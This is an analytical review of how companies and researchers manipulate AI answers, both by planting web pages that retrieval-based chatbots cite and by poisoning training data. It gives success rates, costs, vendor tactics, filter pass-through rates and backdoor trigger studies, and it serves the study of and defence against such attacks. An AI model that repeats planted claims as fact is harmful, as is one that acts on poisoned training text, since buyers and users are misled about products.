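| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

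For each topic, the percentages exclude a platform's answers from before the day it first cited a planted article, and all answers from platforms that never cited one. Over the full week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. If those answers were split evenly among the topics, the citation rate was about 39% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the opinion.

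An AI system could cite an article without passing its planted claims on to the reader. Once Perplexity had found the articles about the concept, it cited them in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. Doubao repeated a marker in 23 of 35 answers.

The weak result for the keyboard is more surprising than the one for the opinion, because no genuine pages about that keyboard existed either. It was possibly weak because later questions were about comparisons and whether to buy, and many pages about real keyboards help to answer those. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

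### Ten more topics

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented concepts, including a toy, a snack shop and a television show, because the first might have been a lucky choice. They published one post about each concept on each of three sites that had worked well before: the news portal Sohu, the programmers' site CSDN, and YouTube. They then asked every platform three questions a day for a week.

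Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted page and 604 (28.8%) repeated a marker. These rates include every platform and every day, so they are not comparable with the 63% in the table. DeepSeek cited no planted pages on any of the ten topics, and excluding it raises the citation rate to 36%.

Nine topics got at least one citation, with rates from 22% for a smart-home device to 58% for a photography project. The tenth, a scented storage box, got none, apparently because the platforms misread its name or changed it to something else. The three physical products had the three lowest rates, which fits the weak result for the keyboard.

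The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 30.4% to 34.4% for the overall citation rate, but this interval is calculated as if the 2,100 answers, which cover only ten topics, were independent. Treating the ten topics as the sample gives a range of roughly 21% to 44%, which is a better guide to what the citation rate might be for another topic.

DeepSeek's result is hard to interpret. DeepSeek may filter out such posts, or its search system may take longer than a week to find them. In the first experiment, some platforms needed more than five days.

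### Why an invented topic is the easiest case

The name "Cactus Gravity Protocol" appears only on planted pages. When someone asks what it is, the search has almost nothing else to return, and the model learned nothing about the subject in training that could contradict those pages. So the pages already nearly meet what Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition in PoisonedRAG, which is that the planted text must be retrieved for the target question.

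People who study search call such gaps "data voids". Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the Wall Street Journal that unverified search results easily sway an AI system on subjects where it lacks expertise, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*.

A buyer who has never heard of a product can't put its name in the question. If they ask for a good blood pressure monitor, the search returns pages about many real monitors, and the planted page has to compete with them all. The 28.8% marker rate is therefore roughly the chance that someone who already asks about an unknown product will read what its maker has planted. It is not an estimate of *d* in the profit formula, the added chance that an answer mentions the product. Reaching people who ask by name would still be valuable to a company with an obscure product, because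 buyers often look up a name before they pay.

### Choosing the site, adding posts and deleting them

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of site matters. They wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims. They published one on a site that AI platforms had often cited in March, and the other on a site that the platforms had rarely or never cited.

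In all five pairs, the article on the preferred site was the first to appear in an answer. The researchers kept adding posts to the other sites, but the most successful of these became visible only after 20 posts, and the team's own WordPress site was still uncited within a week after 40. Each pair used a different destination and different sites, so these counts don't give a general ratio, but the consistent result supports the GEO vendors who sell placement on particular sites.

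More posts on a preferred site brought more citations, though with diminishing returns. The team gave six invented topics between 1 and 20 articles each on Sohu:

| Articles about the topic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations across all platforms | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

Publishing twenty times as many articles brought roughly five times as many citations. One answer can cite several of the articles, so the extra citations may not mean that more answers cited the material. This may help explain why Tang and colleagues found no increase in how often answers named a client when its campaign published more.

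Deleting the material did not immediately remove it from answers. The researchers deleted the 27 articles from the first experiment after eleven days and kept asking questions for four more days. Doubao cited the deleted articles about the concept until the questions ended. Several other platforms also occasionally cited deleted articles, probably from stored copies. A website's removal rate can therefore overstate how quickly a campaign stops working.

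### What $14 bought

To see whether a commercial seller could do the same, Liu and colleagues bought the cheapest option from a Chinese GEO vendor. They posed as researchers who wanted more visibility for a recent publication and gave the vendor an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT. None of the AI platforms or ordinary search engines they checked had any information about it.

The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had delivered 13 public posts on five Chinese sites, and the researchers opened each one to confirm it was real. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated the invented markers. This purchase is the $14 campaign in the earlier calculations, and it cost about a dollar per post.

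The vendor's accounts may have been worth more than its writing. Four of the posts appeared on Toutiao, a ByteDance news site that lets accounts publish freely only if they have at least 1,000 followers and averaged 50 reads per article over the past month. The vendor used accounts with a history of posts about unrelated businesses. The rule would delay a newcomer for weeks or months, but it added very little to what this buyer paid. Such requirements deter manipulation only if people can't cheaply rent accounts that already meet them.

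The purchase shows that paying a vendor can get a planted claim into an AI answer. It is weak evidence of how often this works, because it involved one vendor, one topic without competitors and one platform that picked up the text. It also doesn't show whether the same $14 would get a real product recommended.

### The hot-dog champion

The best-known live test was much simpler. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Ticong (2026) reports in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google's Gemini repeated it too.

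Germain also had few pages to compete with. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic.

One successful trial shows that these systems can be fooled this way, but it gives a very poor estimate of the success rate. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 100%. Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who use hula hoops, and the presenter of the Scientific American podcast found it in Google's AI Overview during their interview. This second success raises the lower limit to about 16%, if the two trials were independent and Germain left out no failures.

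Germain's success seems to conflict with the finding that no platform cited any of the 40 WordPress posts. His website was small, but search engines may already have had a record of it as a working journalist's site, which a new site would lack. Differences in the topics or platforms could also explain the results, so neither result settles whether a company's own website is a good place to plant a claim.

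Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article about a later contest in Paris that ranked her first, but the AI system kept naming Germain. He suspects that his BBC article about the hoax, together with a few blog posts, had given his title more support, even though the BBC article said the title was false. If he is right, the web already had pages on the topic when she published hers. A debunking can also strengthen a false claim if a system counts the repetition as support without accounting for the denial.

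### Ninety days of answers to commercial questions

Chen and Koudas followed subjects where real companies already compete, without publishing any web content of their own. From 24 June to 21 September 2026 they collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the answers concerned US home internet, a market with a few large brands. The rest concerned proposal-writing software that small vendors make for construction and design firms.

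The small models behind these answers were GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for Gemini, and Sonar for Perplexity. Larger models might search more thoroughly or rely on memory differently. Perplexity's model cited nothing in 96% of its answers about home internet, so the findings are mainly about the other two models.

GEO advisers often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions, a summary box, an author's name or structured data, which is machine-readable code that labels what a page contains. Pages with these features get more citations, but the features may not be the cause, because well-known websites also use them more. Question blocks appeared on 43% of pages from the most cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least cited quarter.

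Suppose that a popular website and an obscure one have 100 pages each. Every page on the popular site gets 20 citations and every page on the obscure one gets 5, whether or not it has a question block. If 43 of the popular site's pages and 23 of the obscure site's have a block, pages with a block average 14.8 citations and pages without one average 11.4. The block appears to add 30%, but the difference comes entirely from the popular site using it on more pages.

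Chen and Koudas avoid this error by comparing pages only with other pages on the same website. For page *p* on website *w*, their model is

$$y_{pw}=\alpha_w+\mathbf{x}_{pw}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta}+\varepsilon_{pw}$$

where *y* is the base-2 logarithm of one plus the page's citations, **x** lists the page's features, and **β** gives the effect of each feature. The term α is a separate baseline for each website, which absorbs its fame and anything else that its pages share. The term ε is whatever remains unexplained.

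| Feature of the page | Extra citations, comparing across websites | Extra citations, comparing within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Question block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading | +11.7% | −1.1% |

Every figure in the middle column is statistically significant, but none in the last column is, so most of the usual evidence for the advice disappears. The figures for loading speed compare pages one standard deviation apart, and only 466 pages had speed data. This method can't separate the effect of a feature that a company adds to every page at once from the website's baseline, so such a feature could still help the whole website.

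Pages that closely matched the questions people ask were still cited more often. Pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question got 15.5% more citations than others on the same website. Those with titles one standard deviation closer got 14.1% more, except from ChatGPT, which rewrites the question before it searches. A monitor maker would therefore do better to answer a common question plainly than to add a summary box, but a dishonest seller can do this just as easily.

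### Why retrieval explains so much more

ChatGPT can cite one page on an internet provider's site far more often than another, and all the measured page features together account for only 2.8% of the variation between pages of the same website.

Chen and Koudas counted each page's citations separately on odd and even days, and the two counts correlated at 0.82. From this they estimate that random day-to-day variation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the 90-day totals. Which pages ChatGPT cited therefore depended on systematic factors that the page features did not capture.

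To find it, the researchers sent the home-internet questions through the developer interface 13 more times and recorded every page that ChatGPT's search returned. They counted how often each page came up and how often it was among the first five results. These counts explained 32% of the variation between pages of the same website (95% confidence interval: 24% to 42%). When the researchers shuffled the counts among the pages of each website, the figure dropped to 0.05%.

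The comparison of 32% with 2.8% slightly favours retrieval over page features, since retrieval is a step towards citation and naturally predicts it better. It shows where the selection happens, but not why the search favours one page over another. A page's wording explained little of its search rank. The 32% is probably too low, because the replay took place mostly after the 90 days. The replay explained 42% of the variation in the last days of the collection but only 14% in the first two weeks.

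In the software market, retrieval explained 30% and page features 10%. With only 629 pages, that gap could be due to chance.

A high position on Google did not help much either, so a company can't judge its chances in ChatGPT by looking itself up on Google. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there.

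### Brands that need no page

ChatGPT can cite only pages that its search retrieved, but it can name a brand from memory. Chen and Koudas report a figure of 46% for unprompted brand mentions without a supporting cited page. This may overstate how often ChatGPT names brands from memory, because some of those brands could have come from pages it read but did not cite.

Other results still suggest that the model draws on memory. The researchers asked it to recommend brands for each question without using search. Among brands with equal support from cited pages, the odds of being named in the answer were 5.8 times as high for those the model had recommended from memory.

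In a separate experiment, they attached different brand names to the same product description and told the model that the names were random and carried no information. One description reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another. *The Popular Get More Popular* similarly keeps the pages fixed and replaces the brand with a better-known, less-known or invented one. Both experiments change only the name because an audit of ordinary answers can't separate the effect of a brand's name from that of its content.

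An AI system can name a famous brand from memory, which leaves someone planting web pages for a competitor with no page to outrank. Studying how a brand gets into a model's memory requires training experiments.

### How much of what AI cites is easy to edit

Several audits have measured how often AI answers cite pages that outsiders could have written. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) sorted sources by how hard it is to publish on them. They rated the barrier low for social platforms and personal websites, medium for news media and companies, and high for universities and governments. They asked three AI systems 280 questions about political parties in the United States and Japan, five times each, which gave 4,200 answers.

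According to the paper's summary, low-barrier sources make up about 30% of citations. That is close to Gemini's share for US parties (30.9%), but Gemini's share for Japanese parties was 19.9% and OpenAI's was 7.2%. Sentences in the answers were also less similar to the low-barrier pages than to official or academic ones. As with the planted keyboard, a cited page had not necessarily shaped the text.

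The group repeated the audit with new questions in May 2026. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026) found that GPT-5 had almost stopped citing low-barrier sources. Telling the systems about the user's political views made little difference to what they cited. The questions and the version of Gemini had changed since 2025, so the lower figures don't prove a trend.

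| Audit | Subject | What it counted | OpenAI's system | Google's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochizuki and colleagues, 2025 | Japanese parties | Citations to low-barrier sources | 7.2% | 19.9% |
| Mochizuki and colleagues, 2026 | US parties | Citations to low-barrier sources | At most 0.1% | 12.9% |
| Mochizuki and colleagues, 2026 | Japanese parties | Citations to low-barrier sources | At most 0.1% | 17.2% |
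| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 11 everyday topics | Citations to user-generated pages | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Chen and Koudas, 2026 | US home internet | Citations to Reddit alone | 2.2% | 13.1% |

The rows measure different things, but in every row Google's system cites easily edited sources far more often than OpenAI's does. Part of the difference comes from the search step. The 2026 political audit compared citations with results from Brave, an independent search engine, and systems that cited few official party pages also tended to have few of them in the Brave results for their questions. Brave's results only approximate what these systems retrieve, so the match is imperfect.

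Findings on political questions are also an imperfect guide to shopping questions. A party's policy has an official source, and GPT-5 took 67% of its US citations from the party's own website, but there is no official answer to which monitor is best. For home internet, ChatGPT took 64% of its citations from the providers' own sites, while Gemini took 83% from third parties. Companies can thus influence ChatGPT's sources through their own websites, while Gemini is more open to influence from third-party pages, including planted ones.

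BGR describes another audit, by the marketing software firm Ahrefs, which asked ChatGPT for recommendations in 2025. Blogs and online lists made up roughly 67% of ChatGPT's sources, and nearly 80% of more than 1,000 cited blog posts had been updated that year. BGR infers that recency mattered most, but supporting that claim would also require the dates of the posts ChatGPT did not cite.

None of these audits looked for actual manipulation. They measure opportunity, and an easily edited page may be entirely honest.

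### Empty topics and crowded markets

ChatGPT rarely cites easily edited sources in the audits, but this gives only limited protection against manipulation. After it first found the planted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, it cited them in 7 of 20 answers. It mostly uses better sources when they exist, but may otherwise use whatever the search returns.

Real markets lie between these extremes. A small software vendor is much closer to the invented concept than to a national internet provider, because models contain little information about it and few pages describe it. Planted text is likely to have its greatest commercial effect on real products that few people have written about.

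In a market of famous brands, a lesser-known brand has to beat both the competing pages and what the model learned in training. When answers to the same question about home internet named the same two providers, the same one came first about 80% of the time. The cited pages were far less stable. For Gemini, 47% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website persisted after two weeks, and 29% after ten. For Perplexity, 22% persisted after two weeks and none after ten.

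This turnover gives newcomers regular chances to get a page cited, but the page may disappear within weeks while the famous brand stays in the answer. A vendor's screenshot of one favourable answer, taken the day after a campaign, is therefore little evidence of a lasting effect.

No one has yet run a controlled live-web experiment that tries to push an established brand out of AI answers, perhaps because success would harm a real company. A researcher could avoid that harm by using two invented brands. They could publish pages about the first until AI systems reliably recommend it, then publish pages about the second and count how many pages and weeks it takes to replace the first.

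## Experiments on training data

A company that wants a chatbot to name its product without searching has to get the model to learn about the product in training. Someone must publish the text, a crawler must copy it, and the text must get past the developer's filters. The model must then learn from it in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and later training must leave the effect in place. For the benefit to outlast one model, the next model has to learn about the product too. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence on a commercial model.

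### Getting into the training set

Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages afresh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who buys a lapsed domain on such a list can put new text there for everyone who downloads the dataset later. The researchers also found that an edit to Wikipedia can end up in training data even if a volunteer reverts it within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers snapshots instead, so an edit made just before a snapshot stays in the copy. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

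It is unclear whether dataset makers have closed either route since then, but Wikipedia now looks like a smaller target. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) put Wikipedia's share of one open model's training data at 4.3%, which would let an attacker reach almost 0.3% of the total. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) put it at 0.067% of the documents in a newer dataset, which would reduce the reachable part to about 0.004%. Either the older estimate was too high or Wikipedia's share has shrunk as datasets have included more ordinary web pages.

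Graf and colleagues studied ordinary web pages where anyone might leave a comment. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most open training data, and replaced real comments with planted ones, without posting anything online. They then ran the pages through the filters used for the open model Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
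| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages, so the overall chance is

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or 0.13%. This is the chance for a page picked at random, and most pages have no comments at all. Someone who posts in English only on English pages with comments can skip two of the steps, which raises the chance to roughly one in ten per comment.

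The estimate is too high in another respect, because at most 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and moderators would delete some of what was posted. The simulation also used only one developer's filters.

Buying advertisements is not an easier way to get text into training data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because a browser fetches them only when somebody opens the page.

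### Copies and filters

Developers discard most of the data they collect, much of it because it repeats other data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that removing exact copies cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion, and *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a cut from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a further step that removes near-copies, such as the same document on several domains with different headers. An agency that places one article on fifty sites may therefore have only one copy in the training data.

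Removing duplicate documents misses most repeated comments because the page around each one is different, and it made no difference in Graf and colleagues' simulation. A developer who also removes repeated passages might catch a comment that someone posted thousands of times word for word, but a language model can reword each copy cheaply.

Quality filters remove a lot of planted text, but they don't specifically target it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed 158 documents from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately spoiled training text, through a widely used set of filters. Only 27 passed, and 23 of those (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the filters favoured the sound documents. The filters check whether text reads well, so a well-written false claim about a blood pressure monitor can pass.

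Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65% of documents, while planted gibberish survived in about 1%.

### What the 250 documents did

That difference affects how to read the best-known result in this field, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models read). The team wanted the model to write normally until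 the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

This worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the result depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. This is likely because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

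The experiment did not test whether 250 web pages could change what a model says about a company, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Its trigger was a phrase with no other use, so nothing else in the training data counteracted the planted documents. A known monitor already appears in reviews, manuals and shop listings, which planted praise would have to outweigh. An invented brand is more like the trigger because it has no existing coverage, but the model would still have to learn to recommend it when a buyer describes a need without naming the brand.

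More complicated behaviour seems to need more text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a behaviour planted for AI agents survived later training when the planted text made up 0.1% of the data. At 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Further training on clean text can also weaken a planted behaviour, as Souly and colleagues found with a second trigger, which made a model switch from English to German.

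### Planted preferences between real brands

Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested something much closer to commercial manipulation. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. One of their four attacks used invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson. This attack covered 50 product comparisons and 50 false factual comparisons. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

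The preference survived two rounds of later training, first on example answers and then by preference optimization. The gibberish trigger and an attack that made the model repeat private instructions also survived, but an attack meant to switch off the model's safety training did not.

The abstract's claim that 0.001% is enough applies only to making models produce gibberish. To change preferences, the researchers used a heavy dose and tested nothing lower. If they divided it evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens. They wrote only 40 training conversations per comparison, so at 50 tokens each, every conversation appeared about 500 times. They also added the text directly to the training data, so no filter could remove the copies.

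Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts of planted text on three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. A model trained without the planted text favoured the chosen brand in slightly more than half of the comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that share. The token counts are based on the paper's statement that each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

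| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
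| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The second and fourth rows suggest that preferences, too, depend more on the amount of planted text than on its share of the training data. The two models were trained on almost the same number of planted tokens, and their preferences moved by similar amounts, although the share was ten times as high for the smaller model. The match is looser elsewhere in the results, and the paper does not make this comparison.

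Even the lowest dose for the largest model, 520,000 tokens, is roughly 10,000 comments at about 50 tokens each, far more than 250 documents. If one in ten posted comments ends up in the final dataset, someone would have to post 100,000. That would cost $10 at the hundredth of a cent per automated comment assumed earlier, or $100,000 at the dollar per post that Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor.

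In either case, the buyer would get little for the money, because later training removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose, and the largest kept about 14%. When the comments lacked labels such as "Q" and "A", and so looked most like ordinary writing, the largest model kept none of the shift. With 20 test questions per brand pair, a shift of two or three points could be due to chance.

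The two studies therefore got different results on how well a planted preference lasts. A smaller amount of planted text can't explain why the preference faded in the newer study, since at 0.1% the largest model was trained on about 50 times as much text per comparison as Zhang and Rando's models were. The later training is a likelier explanation. Graf and colleagues used newer example conversations, which perhaps change a model more. Running both training recipes on the same model with a planted preference would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

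Parikh found that after pretraining alone, models already connected certain brands with advice. One model usually completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome half the time. Later training moved the models towards the brand connected with advice. Planted text might therefore have a more lasting effect if it recommends a brand than if it only repeats the name, although Parikh planted no text and so could not test this.

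### How firmly a model holds an implanted claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply training can implant a false claim, since a model might repeat the claim when asked directly but drop it as soon as somebody objects. They took a finished model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, all written as if one false claim were true. They repeated this for 24 claims, from plausible news events to a false law of gravity.

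The models applied the claims as well as repeating them. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote oven software and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Most claims also persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false, or when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Giving the model more time to reason made almost no difference. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much less likely to persist.

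The easiest claims to implant concerned events after the model's original training data ended. In a test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished false claims from true ones. The pattern identified most of the implanted claims as false, but none of those about recent events. Commercial claims often concern similarly recent developments. A model that has not been trained on any information about a monitor released last month has learned nothing that contradicts an invented trial of the monitor's accuracy.

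Documents of many kinds implanted a claim more deeply than paraphrases of a single text, so agencies that copy one press release will probably have less effect. Such heavy training can also damage a model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained smaller models on 10,000 documents about one false fact each, and the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A developer who tested for that might notice that something was wrong.

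These experiments show that training can firmly implant a false claim in a model, but they provide much less evidence about whether an outside company could do this. Slocum and colleagues took a model that had already been trained and trained it further on a mixture that was half planted text. An outside company's documents would be scattered among billions of others, and the model would still go through all its later training.

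### How often a name appears

Most of what models learn about brands comes from text that nobody planted to influence them, and how much they learn depends in large part on how much text there is about the subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents, and further tests indicated that the documents were the cause. Retrieval made answers less dependent on this count.

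*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fitted one curve to four families of models:

$$P(\text{recall})=\sigma(a\log N+b\log f+c)$$

*N* is the size of the model, *f* is how often the topic appears in the training data, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* come from the data. Because *f* enters as a logarithm, raising an obscure company from 10 mentions to 100 adds as much inside the brackets as raising a famous one from 10,000 to 100,000. Larger models also recall rarer topics, so a small amount of planted text may have more effect as models grow.

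The curve describes averages and covers true facts. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets during training. When a fact is introduced and what form of a name the text uses may also matter.

Models might also use how often a brand appears in training text as a shortcut for judging its quality. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) points out that large countries appear more often in training text, so a model could do fairly well by guessing that the more familiar country is larger. A model that applied the same shortcut to monitors would judge the more familiar brand to be better. No one has shown that models do this with products.

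Models favour well-known brands. *The Popular Get More Popular* compared answers about 1,176 brands on the Italian market with web search on and off. A brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off and 0.89 more with it on, so web search did not reduce the advantage of popular brands.

In that study's name-swapping experiment, replacing a page's brand and product names with invented ones lowered it by 0.44 places in a list of five. A little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one, but a better-known brand did not rank significantly higher than a little-known one. Being in the model's memory at all seems to help more than being famous, and relatively little text might be enough to put an unknown company there.

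Manipulating training data offers a modest benefit when the model can see product details. In Chu and Hou's skincare experiments, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings and the brand name explained 1.2%. What the model learned about a brand in training should matter more when a buyer asks a short question and the model answers without looking anything up.

### Survival into the next model

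A planted page can reach later models even after it is deleted, because the archived copy remains. CuraWeb draws on Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so text that a crawler copied in 2013 could still enter a model trained more than ten years later.

The effect is much less certain to carry over. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* asked three AI systems about 50 brands in February and again in September 2026, and the brands' shares of recommendations were almost the same both times (correlation 0.994). Two of the systems answered from memory. But both rounds used the same model versions, so this shows that a model's memory does not change until the developer replaces the model, which is to be expected.

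Preferences can also pass from one model to another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the answers that the open model Tulu 3 learned from during preference optimization. Parikh found that this stage moved Tulu 3's choices towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. He had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If the result holds up, a preference planted in a model widely used to rate answers could reach other models that were never trained on the planted text.

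### Why a buyer would choose retrieval

| | Planting for retrieval | Planting for training | Basis for the training column |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | Within about an hour in the fastest test | When a developer releases a model trained on the text | Inferred from how training works |
| Effect on the answer | An invented business in 22% to 37% of research reports | A shift of 2 to 3 points in a brand comparison, after later training | Measured, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters |
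| Source shown to the user | Often a citation | None | Inferred |
| How to undo it | Remove the page and wait for stored copies to expire | Retrain or replace the model | Inferred |
| How a buyer can check | Ask again and look at the cited pages | Compare with a model that never saw the text | Inferred |

Under the profit formula, planting text in training data has one large advantage, because *h*, the monthly chance that the effect disappears, stays close to zero until the developer replaces the model. It is otherwise a poor purchase, since the buyer pays now for an effect that may arrive next year or never, in a model whose filters and later training outsiders can't see. If the product does become more visible, the cause could be planted text, honest publicity or a change in how the developer trained the model, and a seller could take credit for any of them. The published experiments therefore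 give little support to services that promise a place in model memory, such as geoSurge's "Corpus Engineering".

The same uncertainty protects whoever does it, because an investigator can't trace an uncited answer to the company that paid for the text.

Material that companies plant for other reasons may have the larger effect on memory. For example, crawlers can copy the paid articles that Tang and colleagues studied, at no extra cost to the client. Filters would remove most of these articles, but many concern little-known products, and recall of such products seems to respond to small amounts of text.

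Anyone could test whether planted text ends up in training data by publishing varied pages about an invented brand and then asking each new model about it with search turned off. Liu and colleagues may have started such a test by accident with their "Cactus Gravity Protocol". If a future model can explain the concept without search, some text about it was in the training data, but that text might have been the research paper that describes the hoax.

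## Reported cases of companies manipulating AI answers

Each of the main reported cases leaves at least one of three things unproven: who planted the manipulative text, whether it changed an AI answer, and whether the new answer changed what people bought. In an experiment, researchers know the first because they planted the text themselves.

| Case | Who planted the text | Effect on AI answers | Effect on sales |
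|---|---|---|---|
| Invented wristband, China | An insider working for a broadcaster | Two models recommended it | None, since there was no product |
| Obscure liquor brand, China | Unnamed | Several AI platforms put it in their top ten | Unknown |
| Health forum on Reddit | Sellers, according to the moderators | No documented change | Unknown |
| Instructions for assistants' memories | 31 unnamed companies | Not measured | Unknown |
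| Self-published rankings | The companies, on their own websites | Frequent citations, disputed effect on recommendations | Unknown |

### The wristband that did not exist

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV exposed the GEO trade at its annual consumer-rights gala. According to Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, an industry insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles with fake customer feedback, fake ratings and claims such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The insider published two of them. When the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9 two hours later, it used one of the fake articles as its source, repeated the claims and said the wristband would suit older people.

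That result adds little to the BBC's hot-dog test, because no genuine page about the Apollo-9 existed. In the second stage, the insider spent three days publishing 11 articles posing as expert reviews, industry rankings and a customer's review, and then asked for a good smart health wristband without naming one. Two AI models recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top. This test comes closer to measuring commercial value than asking about an invented name does.

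CCTV did not name the two models or say how many it had tried. Two successes out of two would be much more alarming than two out of twenty, and a television programme has an obvious reason to show the attempts that worked. China Media Project (2026) notes that the insider acted at CCTV's request, so this was a staged demonstration and not a client's campaign. It also describes the trade as embedding hidden instructions, but the articles in CCTV's account were ordinary advertising copy.

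One seller told CCTV's reporter that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get any of them into the top three on any platform. He added that AI systems change every week, so clients have to keep paying for new articles. Mr Li, who runs the program that the insider bought, sells to competing businesses. He said every business hopes to do the "poisoning" itself while others refrain, which is the prisoner's dilemma from Chu and Hou's experiments.

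The blogger aritang writes that a video creator repeated the trick the next day with another fake product, and that AI models now correctly describe the Apollo-9 as CCTV's invention. The blogger attributes the correct answers to news coverage, which has replaced the fake articles as the main source, and says the models are no better at spotting deception. If so, testing a system on a famous case after its exposure will make the system look more resistant to manipulation than it is.

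### The trade after the broadcast

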